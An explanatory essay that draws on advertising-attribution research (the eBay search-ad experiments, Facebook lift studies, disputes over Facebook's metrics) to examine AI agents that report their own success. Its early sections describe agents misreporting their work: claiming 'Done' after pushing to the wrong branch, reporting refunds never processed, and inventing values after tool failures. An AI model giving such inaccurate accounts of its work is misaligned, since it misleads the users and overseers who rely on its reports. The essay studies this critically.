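# When autonomous agents measure their own success: lessons from advertising attribution

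## What does it mean for an agent to measure its own success?

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction at each step. Companies use agents to buy advertising, answer customers, write software and sell products. Often the agent, or the company that supplies it, also reports how the job went, such as how many sales came in, how many customers got help, or whether the program works. People use that report to decide how much to pay the supplier and how much more work to give the agent.

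Online advertising has worked in a similar way for about two decades. The companies that sell ads commonly also count the sales that follow, using some form of attribution, a rule that assigns credit for an outcome to earlier actions. Researchers and advertisers later ran experiments to find out what the ads had caused, and the results often disagreed with the sellers' figures. Most of that evidence is older than today's AI agents, but it addresses much the same problem.

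### Acting, recording and crediting

Measuring success involves three jobs, which are acting, recording what happens afterwards, and deciding how much of the outcome to credit to the action. In a shop that pays commission, the salesperson acts, the till records the sales, and the manager sets the commission rule that assigns credit. The salesperson can argue about the rule but cannot easily ring up a sale that nobody paid for. Software makes it easy for one supplier to do all three jobs.

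Google's Performance Max, an automated way of buying ads across Google's services, comes close to measuring its own success. Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* lists bidding, budget optimization, audiences, creatives and attribution among the tasks the company's AI handles. Kenneth Wilbur, a marketing professor at the University of California, San Diego, writes in *Advertising Measurement* (2026) that the advertiser supplies goals, a budget and things the ad may say, and Google spends the money, designs the ad and "then tells you how well it did". More than a million advertisers used the product by 2025. They still have their own sales records, but these don't show whether an ad brought the customer in. Agents from outside the ad platforms are now gaining access to ad accounts too. Rijo (2026), in *The week AI agents got the ad account*, counted ten tools on a new advertising interface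 at X that let a software agent make changes directly in a live, funded account.

The software company Intercom charges $0.99 each time its customer service agent, Fin, "resolves" a conversation. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "that helped", and "assumed" if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom therefore supplies the agent that answers, the software that records the customer's silence, and the rule that counts that silence as a billable success.

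Other suppliers add a model judge, which is a language model that decides whether an agent's work succeeded. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires the agent to give a complete answer without handing over to a human, and the system's own model judge to agree that the agent resolved the conversation. Atlassian does not yet charge for resolutions but plans to. Zendesk waits 72 hours for any follow-up from the customer and then has a language model read the conversation. As written, these rules require no evidence from outside the conversation, such as whether the customer's router now works.

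With a coding agent, the only record may be the agent's closing message. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real sessions between developers and such agents. In one session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to the wrong branch and reported "Done". The developer wanted to update a pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) that tracked a branch in a contributor's copy of the project. The agent had instead created a new branch in the main repository, so the pull request was not updated. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

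### The incremental effect

Suppose that the record is perfect, and every sale on it took place. There is still the matter of how many of those sales the agent should get credit for. The quantity that settles this is the incremental effect: the outcomes that occurred minus those that would have occurred without the action. Per person, it is

**incremental effect = average outcome with the action − average outcome without the action**

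with both averages taken over the same people. In the usual notation, customer *i* has two potential outcomes: *Y*ᵢ(1) if the agent makes contact and *Y*ᵢ(0) if it does not. Score a purchase as 1 and no purchase as 0. The effect on that customer is *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0). It equals 1 if the contact produced a sale, 0 if it made no difference, and −1 if it put off someone who was about to buy. The average of these differences over all the customers is the incremental effect.

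The second term can't be observed. Once the agent has contacted a customer, nobody can see whether that customer would have bought without the contact. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Wilbur calls it a missing-data problem, and tracking the contacted customers more closely does not supply the missing data. The company has to estimate the second term from people the agent did not contact, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how similar the two groups are.

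The most dependable way to get that likeness is to let chance choose. A holdout is a randomly chosen group from which the company withholds the agent. Since nothing but chance decided who went into it, the holdout differs on average from the contacted group only in not having had the contact, and its average outcome can stand in for the missing term. Where the groups formed in some other way, the comparison mixes two things:

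**observed difference = incremental effect on those contacted + selection effect**

The selection effect is the difference that would have existed between the groups even if the agent had contacted nobody. It comes from who was in each group. The observed difference alone doesn't show how large the selection effect is or whether it is positive or negative.

### One hundred claimed, ninety recorded, about ten caused

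A sales agent contacts 1,000 customers and reports 100 sales. The company's order ledger shows 90. (Perhaps ten customers agreed to buy in the chat and never completed the order.) The company had also set aside a random holdout of 1,000 similar customers, and the ledger shows 80 sales among them. If all 90 recorded sales are among the 100 that the agent reported, the claim breaks down like this:

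**100 claimed = 10 that did not happen + 80 that would have happened anyway + 10 that the agent caused**

The incremental effect is 90/1,000 − 80/1,000, or one extra sale for every hundred customers contacted.

The ten missing sales are cases of false success, where an agent claims a task is done but the state of the system shows it is not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that tells a traveller it has updated a reservation and processed a $686 refund, when the airline's database has no record of either. The 80 are cases of overattribution, where an ad or an agent is credited with outcomes that would have happened anyway.

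Checking the ledger removes only the false successes. It brings the figure down from 100 to 90, all of them real orders. A company that pays commission on those 90 still pays for 80 sales that would have happened without the agent. A more careful audit can't identify those 80, because the ledger entry looks the same whether the agent persuaded the customer or the customer would have bought anyway. A holdout can also mislead if the company relies on the agent's count. Comparing the 100 reported sales with the 80 in the holdout suggests that the agent caused 20, twice the true figure of 10. The company needs the same trustworthy record for both groups.

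The figure of ten is a net effect, so the agent might have won fifteen customers and driven away five. It is also only a rough estimate with groups of this size. The standard error of the difference is about 12 sales, so a gap of ten could easily arise by chance even if the agent had no effect. A real company would want much larger groups before it paid anyone based on the result.

Without the random holdout, the company compares 1,000 customers the agent chose to contact with 1,000 it passed over. If the first group makes 90 purchases and the second makes 30, the observed difference is 60 sales. The agent caused only 10 of them, so it looks six times as effective as it is. The other 50 are a selection effect, because the customers it chose would have made 80 purchases without any contact, compared with 30 for those it passed over.

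The same two errors occur in the other jobs, though it takes some thought to work out what the "without" term includes. For a support agent, it includes the customers who would have found the answer on the help page. For a coding agent, it is whatever the developer would have produced in the same time by other means, and it is rarely zero.

### Neither error needs an intent to deceive

A gap between 100 and 10 can arise without dishonesty. In the last example the agent went to the most likely buyers, as a good salesperson does. The consultancy BCG makes this point about systems that choose the next offer for each customer. Many companies score these systems by giving full credit to the last contact before a purchase. This is similar to last-click attribution, which gives all the credit for a sale to the last ad clicked before it. But the system chose those customers because they were already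 more likely to buy, so as it gets better at predicting purchases, it can get credit for more of them whether or not it changes anybody's mind.

A convenient definition can do as much damage. *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, a guide for buyers on Fin's own website, warns against relying on containment, the share of conversations that end without a handover to a human, because it includes both satisfied customers and those who gave up. Intercom's assumed resolution shares some of that weakness. Sher confirms that a customer who is frustrated with the answer and leaves counts as a resolution, and the client pays for it. Intercom has closed several of the gaps. It deducts the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation, and it does not count a clarifying question that goes unanswered or bill for a handover when Fin detects frustration. But a customer who telephones instead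 still counts as a success, as does one who had solved the problem before Fin replied. The first is closer to false success and the second is overattribution, but the definition counts them the same way.

A vendor could choose such a rule in good faith, because silence is easier to observe than a solved problem. But vendors also have an incentive to choose it. The Fin guide itself notes that most vendors use their own AI to grade their own work, which creates a conflict of interest, especially when the same metric determines the bill.

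Faulty instruments can also mislead an agent. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked language models for facts that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and rigged the tool so that it never returned a usable value. With a typical business prompt, their main test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported the failure honestly every time the tool's reply carried an error status. When the status was "ok" but the value was blacked out, garbled or missing, the model sometimes stated a value anyway or invented a reason for refusing. It did one or the other in nearly half the cases with blacked-out values.

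An agent can also mistake a sensible repair for a successful one. In another session that Yang and colleagues studied, a coding agent added steps to create some missing database tables and told the user that this ensured the tables would exist. But the routine those steps called discarded every block of instructions because each began with a comment, and when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared.

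Measuring whether an agent overstates its success usually doesn't require knowing its motive. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as overclaiming when its final response reports work that its transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. This definition "requires no inference about intent", so researchers can score a run without deciding whether the agent lied. Some credit-taking is deliberate, though. Wilbur cites Honey, a browser extension owned by PayPal, which replaced influencers' referral codes with its own and so took commissions that were due to them. A merchant who checked only that the orders were genuine would have missed the substitution.

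### Why advertising is an informative precedent

Advertising combined these roles early and on a large scale. Ad sellers often kept the records linking ads to sales, and the people who might have objected had reasons not to. Wilbur, in a section titled "Grading Your Own Homework", blames conflicts of interest between advertisers and the people who act for them. Agencies' pay usually depends on how much the client spends, regardless of what the spending achieves, and the platforms' own estimates typically come from undisclosed methods that no neutral party audits.

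The case is especially useful because people later tested the numbers. An advertiser can switch ads off for a random set of people or places and count the sales in its own books. Economists at eBay did this with paid search ads in a random sample of US cities, and published the results in 2015. The sales credited to the ads fell, but actual sales did not. For searches that included eBay's name, shoppers clicked the free link to the site instead of the paid one. Later, researchers at the Kellogg School of Management and Meta used a large collection of Meta's advertising experiments to check whether statistical models could estimate the ads' effect accurately without a control group. The models mostly overestimated the effect, and the size of the error varied considerably between advertisers. Few AI agents have been tested in this way.

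Advertising attribution is a stronger precedent for errors about what caused an outcome than for errors about whether the outcome happened. eBay's sales were real and recorded in its own books, and only the credit for them was wrong. An AI agent that reports its own task as complete can also be wrong about whether anything happened, and the best evidence on that error comes from studies of the agents themselves.

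## How far did advertising attribution overstate what ads caused?

### How the rules divide the credit

On Monday a woman sees a banner for a $100 pair of running shoes on a news site. On Wednesday she scrolls past a video ad for the same shoes on a social network. On Friday she types the shop's name into a search engine, clicks the ad at the top of the page and buys the shoes. Any or all of the three ads might deserve credit for the sale.

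Last-click attribution gives the search ad the whole $100. Multi-touch attribution rules split the money among several ads. *Measuring the Effects of Advertising* (Lewis, Rao and Reiley, 2015) cites one from Google's analytics service that gave 40% to the first ad, 40% to the last, and shared the remaining 20% among any in between. A rule could also split the money equally.

| | Banner | Video | Search ad | Total |
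|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last click | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| 40/20/40 | $40 | $20 | $40 | $100 |
| Equal split | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 | $100 |
| Actual effect, if she had decided to buy on Sunday | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The first three rows each add up to $100 because the rules start from the sale and divide it. If the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ sum to 1, the total credit always equals the price of the shoes. But for someone who had already decided to buy the shoes, the incremental effect is $100 − $100 = $0. Changing the weights only moves the $100 from one ad to another. Fitting them to data with a more sophisticated model doesn't help as long as they still have to sum to 1.

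Companies had practical reasons for using these rules anyway. Around 0.2% of display ads get a click, so a company that counts only clicks can keep just one record in 500. Last-click also has some intuitive appeal, since it seems that the sale wouldn't have happened without the final click. That may be roughly right for an unknown brand. But if a famous shop runs 100,000 ads and gets 200 clicks, some of those 200 people would have reached the site without the ad, by typing in the address or using the free link further down the page.

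### eBay switches off its search ads

eBay was a very famous shop, and it spent heavily on search ads. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, report what happened when the company stopped buying some of them.

The first test covered searches that included the word "eBay". The company stopped advertising on those searches at Yahoo and Microsoft but continued at Google for comparison. Almost all the visitors who had arrived through the paid link (99.5%) now arrived through the free one, so the ads had no measurable short-term benefit. A last-click count would have made them look excellent, because a person who searches for "ebay shoes" is very likely to be about to buy shoes on eBay.

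Searches that didn't mention eBay, such as "used guitar", were a harder case, because the free link to eBay might be far down the page or missing. For these the company switched off the ads in a randomly chosen set of the country's 210 media markets and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. Blake and colleagues could then put the experimental return next to the one that an analyst would have calculated from past data:

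| Method | Return on ad spending |
|---|---|
| Past sales against past ad spending | 4,173% |
| The same, adjusting for date and place | 1,632% |
| Randomized experiment | −63% |

A return of −63% means eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent on these ads, at least in the short term. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −124% to −3%, but even the top of that range is far below 1,632%.

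The past data were so misleading because search advertising bills rise with demand. When more people want guitars, more people search for them and click on eBay's ads, so eBay pays for more clicks. Its sales rise in the same weeks and cities as its ad spending. Adjusting for date and place removes some of this correlation, but not the part caused by local surges in interest, which raise clicks and sales together.

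New and infrequent buyers bought more when they saw eBay's ads, but most of the spending went on clicks from regular customers who would have come anyway. According to Lewis and colleagues, Blake and colleagues estimated that eBay had been wasting tens of millions of dollars a year.

It is less clear how far the result applies to other companies, because eBay had no rivals advertising on its name. A company that withdraws its ad while a competitor is bidding for the top spot may lose some customers to that competitor. *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices* (Rao and Simonov, 2018) examined what other advertisers did after the press reported the eBay experiment. Among companies that, like eBay, faced no competing ads on their own name, an estimated 11% stopped advertising on it. Rao and Simonov found no sign that companies ran more experiments of their own, although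 the news coverage had also described how cheap and valuable these were.

### Busy days online

Search ads are an obvious place to look for this problem, because the customer has just typed in what she wants. Lewis and colleagues found a similar problem with display ads, which appear whether or not anyone has asked for them, and called it activity bias in a 2011 paper.

One of their examples is a one-day campaign for a national brand on Yahoo. That day, people who saw the ad made about twice as many searches related to the brand as they normally did. An analyst with only those records might have concluded that the ad had doubled interest in the brand. But Yahoo had also shown an unrelated ad to a randomly chosen control group, and their searches for the brand jumped by almost as much. The difference between the two groups was about 5%.

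People have to be online to see an online ad, and people who are online more than usual tend to do more of everything, including searching, signing up for services and shopping. Comparing the same people before and after they see an ad therefore doesn't isolate the ad's effect. Their age, income and taste are the same as last week, but the ad reached them on a day when they were more active online.

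Companies that sold measurement were more confident. In 2008 the president of comScore, a large supplier of online advertising data, wrote that measuring the effect of an online ad on online sales was "straightforward": find out who has seen the ad, then compare what they bought with what everybody else bought. He reported improvements of up to 300%. Lewis and colleagues point out that if ads were really that effective, advertisers would have to be buying far too few of them. (They weren't disinterested either. They did much of the research at Yahoo, and by 2015 two of them worked at Google and one at Microsoft. All three companies sell advertising.)

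### Fifteen campaigns on Facebook

comScore's comparison was crude, and a good statistician would at least adjust for differences between the people who saw the ad and the people who didn't. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, tested whether that is enough. They took 15 campaigns that advertisers had run on Facebook as randomized experiments in 2015, threw away the control groups, and tried to recover the right answers from the remaining data.

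They measured the results as lift:

**lift = extra purchases the ads caused among people who saw them ÷ purchases those same people would have made without the ads**

One retailer's campaign shows how the calculation works. Facebook randomly assigned 70% of 25.5 million users to a test group that could see the ads and 30% to a control group that could not. (Whenever the retailer's ad would have appeared to someone in the control group, Facebook showed the runner-up in the auction instead.) In the test group 0.045% of people bought something, against 0.033% in the control group, a difference of 0.012 percentage points. (The paper multiplies all the rates by a secret number to disguise them, but this doesn't affect the lift.) Only 37% of the test group saw an ad, and the ads can't have affected the rest, so the effect on those who did see one was about 0.012 ÷ 0.37, or 0.033 points. These people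 bought at a rate of 0.079%. Without the ads the rate would have been 0.046%, so the lift was about 73%.

Without a control group, an analyst would see that 0.079% of the people who saw the ad bought something, compared with 0.025% of those who didn't see it, and would calculate a lift of about 216%. (The paper gives 316%, which is the first rate as a percentage of the second rather than the increase.) The ads caused 0.033 percentage points of the 0.054-point gap between the groups. The other 0.021 points came from a selection effect, meaning that the people who saw the ad were already more likely to buy.

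In this campaign the adjustments worked fairly well. The researchers had each user's age, gender, location, number of friends and activity on Facebook, along with census data for the neighbourhood and a score that summarized thousands of behavioural variables. With all of these, several methods estimated lifts between 74% and 100%, compared with the true lift of 73%.

In another campaign, the lift was only 2.4%, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. Only 6.6% of the test group saw the ads, and they bought at about forty times the rate of those who didn't see them. About 98% of that gap was due to selection, because Facebook's system was very good at finding people who were already going to buy. The closest estimate of the lift from any of the statistical methods was 1,306%.

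Another campaign also had a lift of 2.4%, but almost every method with a full set of adjustments underestimated it, giving a negative number that would mean the ads had driven customers away.

Fourteen of the 15 campaigns tracked purchases. In seven of those, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. Most errors were overestimates, and no method was reliably better than the others.

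An analyst would not have seen the usual warning signs. The standard check on a matching method is whether the matched groups look alike on everything the analyst can observe, and they did in every campaign, including the one with the 1,306% estimate.

### Hundreds more, with better methods

Fifteen campaigns is a small sample, and the statistical methods were fairly traditional. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the exercise with 663 comparisons between a test group and a control group, drawn from 563 Facebook experiments representative of the large ones advertisers ran in the United States. They had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, including Facebook's own estimate of how likely that user was to do what the advertiser wanted. They believe these data were close to the best available on any ad platform and better than an advertiser or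 outside measurement company could normally get.

They used two methods. The first, a form of matching, estimates each person's chance of seeing the ad, then compares people with similar chances who did and did not see it. The second, double machine learning, trains one model to predict who will see the ad and another to predict who will buy, then checks whether the two models' errors are related. If people who unexpectedly saw the ad also tended to buy unexpectedly, the method treats that as the effect of the ad.

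The table gives the median lift for each method. Marketers describe the steps toward a purchase as a funnel, with page views at the top and purchases at the bottom.

| Outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper funnel (such as viewing a page) | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle funnel (such as adding to a cart) | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Lower funnel (such as a purchase) | 5% | 24% | 64% |

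Double machine learning was the better method on average, but it still estimated the median lift at nearly three times the experimental figure for the upper funnel and nearly five times for the lower. In about three-quarters of cases, its estimate differed from the experimental result by more than chance could explain. Both methods usually improved on the raw comparison between people who saw the ad and people who didn't, but neither reliably matched the experiments.

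Dividing every estimate by three or five wouldn't have fixed this, because the size of the error varied too much. For upper-funnel results with a true lift of around 77%, the middle half of the machine-learning estimates ran from 96% to 554%. For a group of lower-funnel results with a true lift of around 4%, the middle half ran from −62% to 41%, and dividing a negative estimate by three or five leaves it negative.

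These experiments also show that the ads often worked. The ads had a statistically significant positive effect on 1,160 of the 1,673 outcomes the advertisers tracked. The sample includes only large campaigns by companies that chose to run experiments, so it may not represent advertisers in general.

All three authors had ties to Facebook. Moakler worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company, and owned its stock. Gordon and Zettelmeyer took part-time jobs there, at three hours a week, to get access to the data. Their conclusion that advertisers still need experiments is convenient for Meta, which offers them at no extra charge. Still, it's hard to see why Meta would want to exaggerate how badly statistical methods do on its own data.

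A careful analyst would use these methods instead of an attribution rule. Each is meant to estimate how many people would have bought without the ad. Last-click attribution includes no such estimate, so the results for double machine learning probably overstate how well simpler methods do.

### Why thousands of variables were not enough

Even 5,000 facts about a person can fail to explain why she saw an ad, because of when Facebook decides to show it.

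The advertiser chooses an audience, such as women aged 18 to 49, and an objective, such as purchases. Whenever a woman in that audience opens Facebook, the system runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach her. The winner depends on each advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad, and the system's estimate of how likely she is to buy. During the campaign, the system learns what sort of person tends to buy and raises the bids for similar people. Gordon and colleagues separate three sources of selection in who sees the ad. The woman has to be online, which is activity bias again, and the system has to favour her as a likely buyer. The advertiser also has to outbid its competitors for her, which usually happens when she is worth more to it than to them.

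The analyst, working after the campaign, has much less information than the ad system had. In the larger study, Facebook recorded most of the facts about each user on the Sunday before the campaign began. It saved only one estimate of how likely each user was to buy, made when the ad was first a candidate to be shown to them, though the system kept updating its predictions after that. Suppose two women looked identical on that Sunday, and on Wednesday one of them began shopping for running shoes. The system raises its estimate that she will buy and shows her the ad on Thursday, and she buys on Friday. The two women are still identical in the analyst's data, so it looks as though one of them saw the ad by chance and then bought.

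Statisticians call the assumption that fails here unconfoundedness. If *W* records whether a person saw the ad and *X* is everything the analyst knows about her, then in the notation of potential outcomes it is

**(*Y*(1), *Y*(0)) ⊥ *W* | *X***

Among people with the same *X*, whether someone saw the ad must be unrelated to whether she was going to buy. The second woman violates this assumption because her shopping on Wednesday affected both whether she saw the ad and whether she was going to buy. The assumption can't be tested without an experiment.

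A bigger database could help in principle, but the platform would have to record, for every auction, everything that affected whether the ad took part, won and reached the screen. Gordon and colleagues estimate that Facebook runs billions of auctions a day, each with hundreds of relevant data points, and they doubt that any company could justify the cost of keeping them just to measure ads. In the earlier study, they calculated that for some campaigns a missing variable would have to explain more than all of their existing variables combined to correct the estimates.

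Even with perfect records, the method would be difficult to apply because it needs people who were equally likely to see the ad, with only luck determining which of them did. This can happen when one user stops scrolling just before she reaches the ad, or when the advertiser's daily budget runs out an hour before another user logs on. But as the system gets better at choosing its targets, luck has less effect on who sees the ad.

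The small size of most advertising effects makes matters worse. Lewis and colleagues work through an example based on typical figures from 19 retail experiments at Yahoo. Over two weeks, customers spend $7 each on average, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. A campaign costs 14 cents per customer and raises sales by 5%, or 35 cents. At a 50% margin that is 17.5 cents of profit, a healthy return of 25%. The share of the variation in spending that the ad explains, with two groups of equal size, is

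***R*² = ¼ × (0.35 ÷ 75)² ≈ 0.0000054**

Now suppose the people who saw the ad were already slightly keener shoppers, and that this difference explains 0.0001 of the variation. No analyst would expect to notice that a factor this small was missing from a model. But by the same formula, it corresponds to a difference of $1.50 per person, more than four times the effect of the ad. The analyst would see a gap of $1.85 instead of 35 cents and calculate a return of about 560% instead of 25%.

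The errors were smaller for campaigns aimed at new customers than for remarketing, which targets people who have already dealt with the company. They were also smaller when few people would have bought without the ads, because there were fewer sales that could be wrongly credited to the ads. Even in these cases, the average error remained high.

### Sales that the rules miss

Attribution can also give ads too little credit. Rules that require a click leave out everybody who saw the ad, didn't click, and bought later, and rules that count only online sales leave out purchases made in shops.

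In 2007, Lewis and Reiley ran an experiment at Yahoo. They matched about 1.6 million customers of a large North American retailer to their Yahoo accounts to track purchases online and in stores. They made 81% of these customers eligible to see the retailer's ads and kept the rest as a control group. Sales rose by nearly 5%, which would have earned the retailer almost a 100% return. They estimated that 93% of the increase occurred in stores and that 78% came from people who never clicked on an ad. A system that counted only clicks followed by online orders would have missed nearly all of the increase.

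The naive comparison was wrong here too, but it understated the ads' effect, whereas it overstated the effect of most of the Facebook campaigns. When Lewis and Reiley ignored their control group and compared people who had seen the ads with people who hadn't, the ads appeared to reduce sales by three times as much as they had actually increased them. People who spent a lot of time on Yahoo tended to buy less from this retailer, with or without the ads.

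These figures are less certain than they sound. A simple comparison of the random groups found no statistically significant effect, even with over a million people. Lewis and Reiley got a significant result only by assuming that, without the ads, the differences between people who saw them and people who didn't would have stayed constant over time. The split between store and online sales also depends on that assumption. A follow-up experiment with equal groups and better data also found an increase of about 5%, again with a wide margin of error. Yahoo sold the ads, so it had an interest in the result. I expect the general point to hold for any retailer that sells mostly in stores, but the 93% comes from one company in 2007.

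Last-click attribution also gives too little credit to earlier ads. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment in which display ads led people to search for the brand. Some of those people then clicked on a search ad, which got the credit. In the running shoes example, Monday's banner may be why the woman typed in the shop's name on Friday. So an advertiser can overestimate the total effect of its ads and still underpay for some of them.

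### Can a biased number still rank campaigns?

Advertisers often just need to decide whether to keep paying for a campaign, or which of two campaigns should get more money. A biased estimate of a campaign's effect may be good enough for that.

Whether an overstated estimate leads to a bad decision depends on the lift the advertiser needs to break even. For lower-funnel outcomes, the median true lift was 5% and the median machine-learning estimate was 24%. With those figures, a company that breaks even at 3% would continue the campaign either way, but one that needs 10% would keep paying for ads that lose money if it relied on the estimate. *Close Enough?* leaves open how often such errors change decisions, because there is no good general account of how advertisers make them.

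Using clicks to rank ads has more support. Lewis and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume that more clicks are better when comparing similar ads from one company, and automated systems use click rates to choose between versions of an ad. In work related to *Close Enough?*, Gordon and colleagues found that last-click sales can help predict a campaign's true lift, once experiments on other campaigns have shown how the two are related.

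The Facebook results allow a rough check of whether the estimates rank outcomes correctly. Gordon and colleagues sort the outcomes into ten groups by true lift and report the median estimate for each. For the upper funnel, the machine-learning estimates mostly rise with true lift, from about 23% in the lowest group to between 280% and 340% in the top three. They are far too high, but they would put the groups in roughly the right order. For the lower funnel, which includes purchases, the estimates show almost none of that order. The medians for the first seven groups are 12%, 29%, 8%, 20%, −7%, 9% and 17%, while true lift rises from slightly below zero to 14.5%. Only the top two groups have clearly higher medians.

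Matching, the more biased of the two methods, did better at ranking campaigns. Its lower-funnel medians rise steadily from 32% in the fifth group to 343% in the tenth. A more biased estimate can therefore be more useful for ranking. But these are medians of large groups, and the estimates for individual campaigns overlap a great deal, so an advertiser could easily rank two ordinary campaigns in the wrong order.

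Ranking is also least reliable when the campaigns reach different kinds of people. Remarketing targets customers who have already shown an interest, and the statistical methods made their largest errors there. Most of those errors were overestimates, so an advertiser who moved money towards the campaign with the highest number would probably spend too much on people who were already likely to buy. At eBay, ranking ads by last-click sales per dollar would likewise have put the ads on its own name near the top, even though they had no measurable effect.

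## What went wrong when ad platforms reported their own results?

Working out what caused a sale is difficult, but ad platforms have also got simpler things wrong, such as how long people watched a video, how many people an ad could reach, and how much money a shop took in. Anyone with the raw records could check these figures by counting, without running an experiment, but the platform usually holds the records.

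### How long people watched Facebook's videos

In September 2016 Facebook apologized to advertisers for overstating the average time people spent watching a video on its site. As Facebook explained in *An Update on Facebook Video Marketing Metrics*, the figure should have been the total time spent watching, divided by the number of people who played the video. The company had divided the total by only the number of views that lasted three seconds or more. If *T* is the total time, *N* the number of people who played the video and *n* the number who stayed for at least three seconds, then

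**correct average = *T* ÷ *N***

**reported average = *T* ÷ *n***

Suppose ten people play a 20-second video. Six of them scroll past after one second and four watch for 16 seconds. The total is 70 seconds, so the correct average is 7 seconds. Facebook's formula divides 70 by 4 and gives 17.5 seconds.

The reported average is too high by a factor of *N* ÷ *n*, here 10 ÷ 4, or two and a half. The error therefore depends only on the share of people who leave in the first three seconds, and the videos that drive most people away gain the most from it. It can even put two videos in the wrong order:

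| | Left after 1 second | Stayed | Correct average | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 6 people | 4 people, for 16 seconds each | 7 seconds | 17.5 seconds |
| Video B | Nobody | 10 people, for 10 seconds each | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |

Facebook told an ad-buying agency that the mistake had inflated average viewing times by 60% to 80%. According to Fortune (2018), a group of advertisers who sued the company put the figure at 150% to 900% after their lawyers reviewed about 80,000 pages of internal records. If the formula was the only problem, these estimates imply that different shares of viewers left within three seconds: roughly four in ten for an error of 60% to 80%, six in ten for 150%, and nine in ten for 900%.

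Facebook and the advertisers also disagreed about when Facebook knew. The company said it had found the error about a month before its statement and fixed it immediately. It had posted a notice in its help pages for advertisers about two weeks before the Wall Street Journal reported the story, according to Streaming Media's *Facebook Measurement Mistake Overstates Video View Time*. The advertisers alleged that Facebook's engineers had known for more than a year. Cohen Milstein's *LLE One, LLC v. Facebook*, a summary by one of the law firms that represented them, says that several advertisers had reported odd results in 2015, such as average watch times as long as the video. The formula can even produce an average longer than the video. If the four people who stayed for Video A had watched all 20 seconds, the reported average would have been 21.5 seconds.

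Facebook admitted the miscalculation but called the lawsuit "without merit". It agreed to pay $40 million to settle, and a judge gave final approval in June 2020. The case never went to trial, so the size of the error and the date Facebook learned of it are still in dispute.

The company also said the mistake did not affect anyone's bill. Even if that is true, an advertiser can pay the correct price for each ad and still buy too many. Bailey (2016), reporting for the Associated Press, cited analysts who thought agencies may have used the figure to decide how to divide their spending between Facebook and its competitors.

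### An audience of accounts

When an advertiser chose whom to target, Facebook's ad setup pages displayed "Potential Reach", an estimate of how many people the ad could reach. An internal document called it "arguably the single most important number" on those pages.

The figure estimated the number of accounts, but Meta always presented it as a number of people. In *DZ Reserve v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a federal appeals court in California noted that nobody disputed either point. There are more accounts than people because businesses and clubs have accounts, some people have several, and other accounts are fake.

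An industry group, the Video Advertising Bureau, found the problem by comparing Facebook's estimates with population figures. MediaPost's *Meta Can't Force Advertisers To Arbitrate Claims Over Inflated Metrics* (2025) reports that the estimates exceeded the population in every US state. A small-business owner drew on the bureau's report when she sued Facebook in 2018, and other advertisers later took over the case.

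The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook sold ads based on ‘wrong data,’ manager claimed* (2021) reports on the advertisers' court filing in the lawsuit, which quotes internal emails. According to the filing, the product manager in charge of Potential Reach proposed a more accurate definition in mid-2018, but executives turned it down because the effect on revenue would be "significant". He replied that it was "revenue we should have never made". Facebook said the allegations had no merit.

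The size of the overstatement is much less clear. The filing cites internal research from early 2018 which found that removing duplicate accounts would lower the figure by 10%. *Facebook User Reach Litigation*, from the advertisers' lawyers at Cohen Milstein, puts the possible overstatement at 200% to 400%. In Chicago, it says, Potential Reach for 18-to-34-year-olds was about four times the number of real people of that age with Facebook accounts. The 10% covers only duplicates, but that hardly explains such a large gap. The appeals court noted the disagreement and did not resolve it.

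Facebook argues that Potential Reach was an estimate and that advertisers pay when their ad appears or is clicked. The advertisers reply that they bought more ads, at higher prices, because the audience looked bigger. Facebook also pointed to its disclaimers. From September 2017 it told advertisers that the estimates were "not designed to match population or census estimates", and in 2020 it added that they depended on how many accounts each person used. The appeals court said that none of these disclaimers clearly told advertisers that Potential Reach measured accounts.

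The court ruled by two votes to one that advertisers could sue as a group. It was not deciding whether Meta had defrauded anyone, and no court has decided that in the eight years since the first complaint. The dissenting judge thought that too many of the questions would have a different answer for each advertiser. A jury was due to hear the case in October 2025, but the trial judge, James Donato, cancelled the date during a US government shutdown. Meta had meanwhile asked him to send most of the advertisers to private arbitration. He refused because Meta had fought the case in court for seven years before asking. His December 2 decision, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Arbitration* (2025), is the latest ruling. Meta has appealed, and MediaPost's *Advertisers Battle '11th-Hour' Meta Arbitration Bid* reported in 2026 that the appeals court had not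 yet set a hearing date.

### Shipping and tax in the sales figures

Shops ads promote products that people can buy through a shop on Facebook or Instagram. Samujjal Purkayastha worked on them as a product manager at Meta from 2022 until the company dismissed him in February 2025. He then brought a whistleblower complaint to an employment tribunal in London, alleging that Meta overstated the return on these ads.

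The usual measure is return on ad spend, which is the sales credited to an ad divided by what the ad cost. Suppose a merchant pays $20 for ads that lead to a $100 order, and the customer also pays $10 for shipping and $8 in tax. The return on the goods alone is 100 ÷ 20 = 5. Including shipping and tax raises it 18%, to 118 ÷ 20 = 5.9, although the merchant has earned nothing more.

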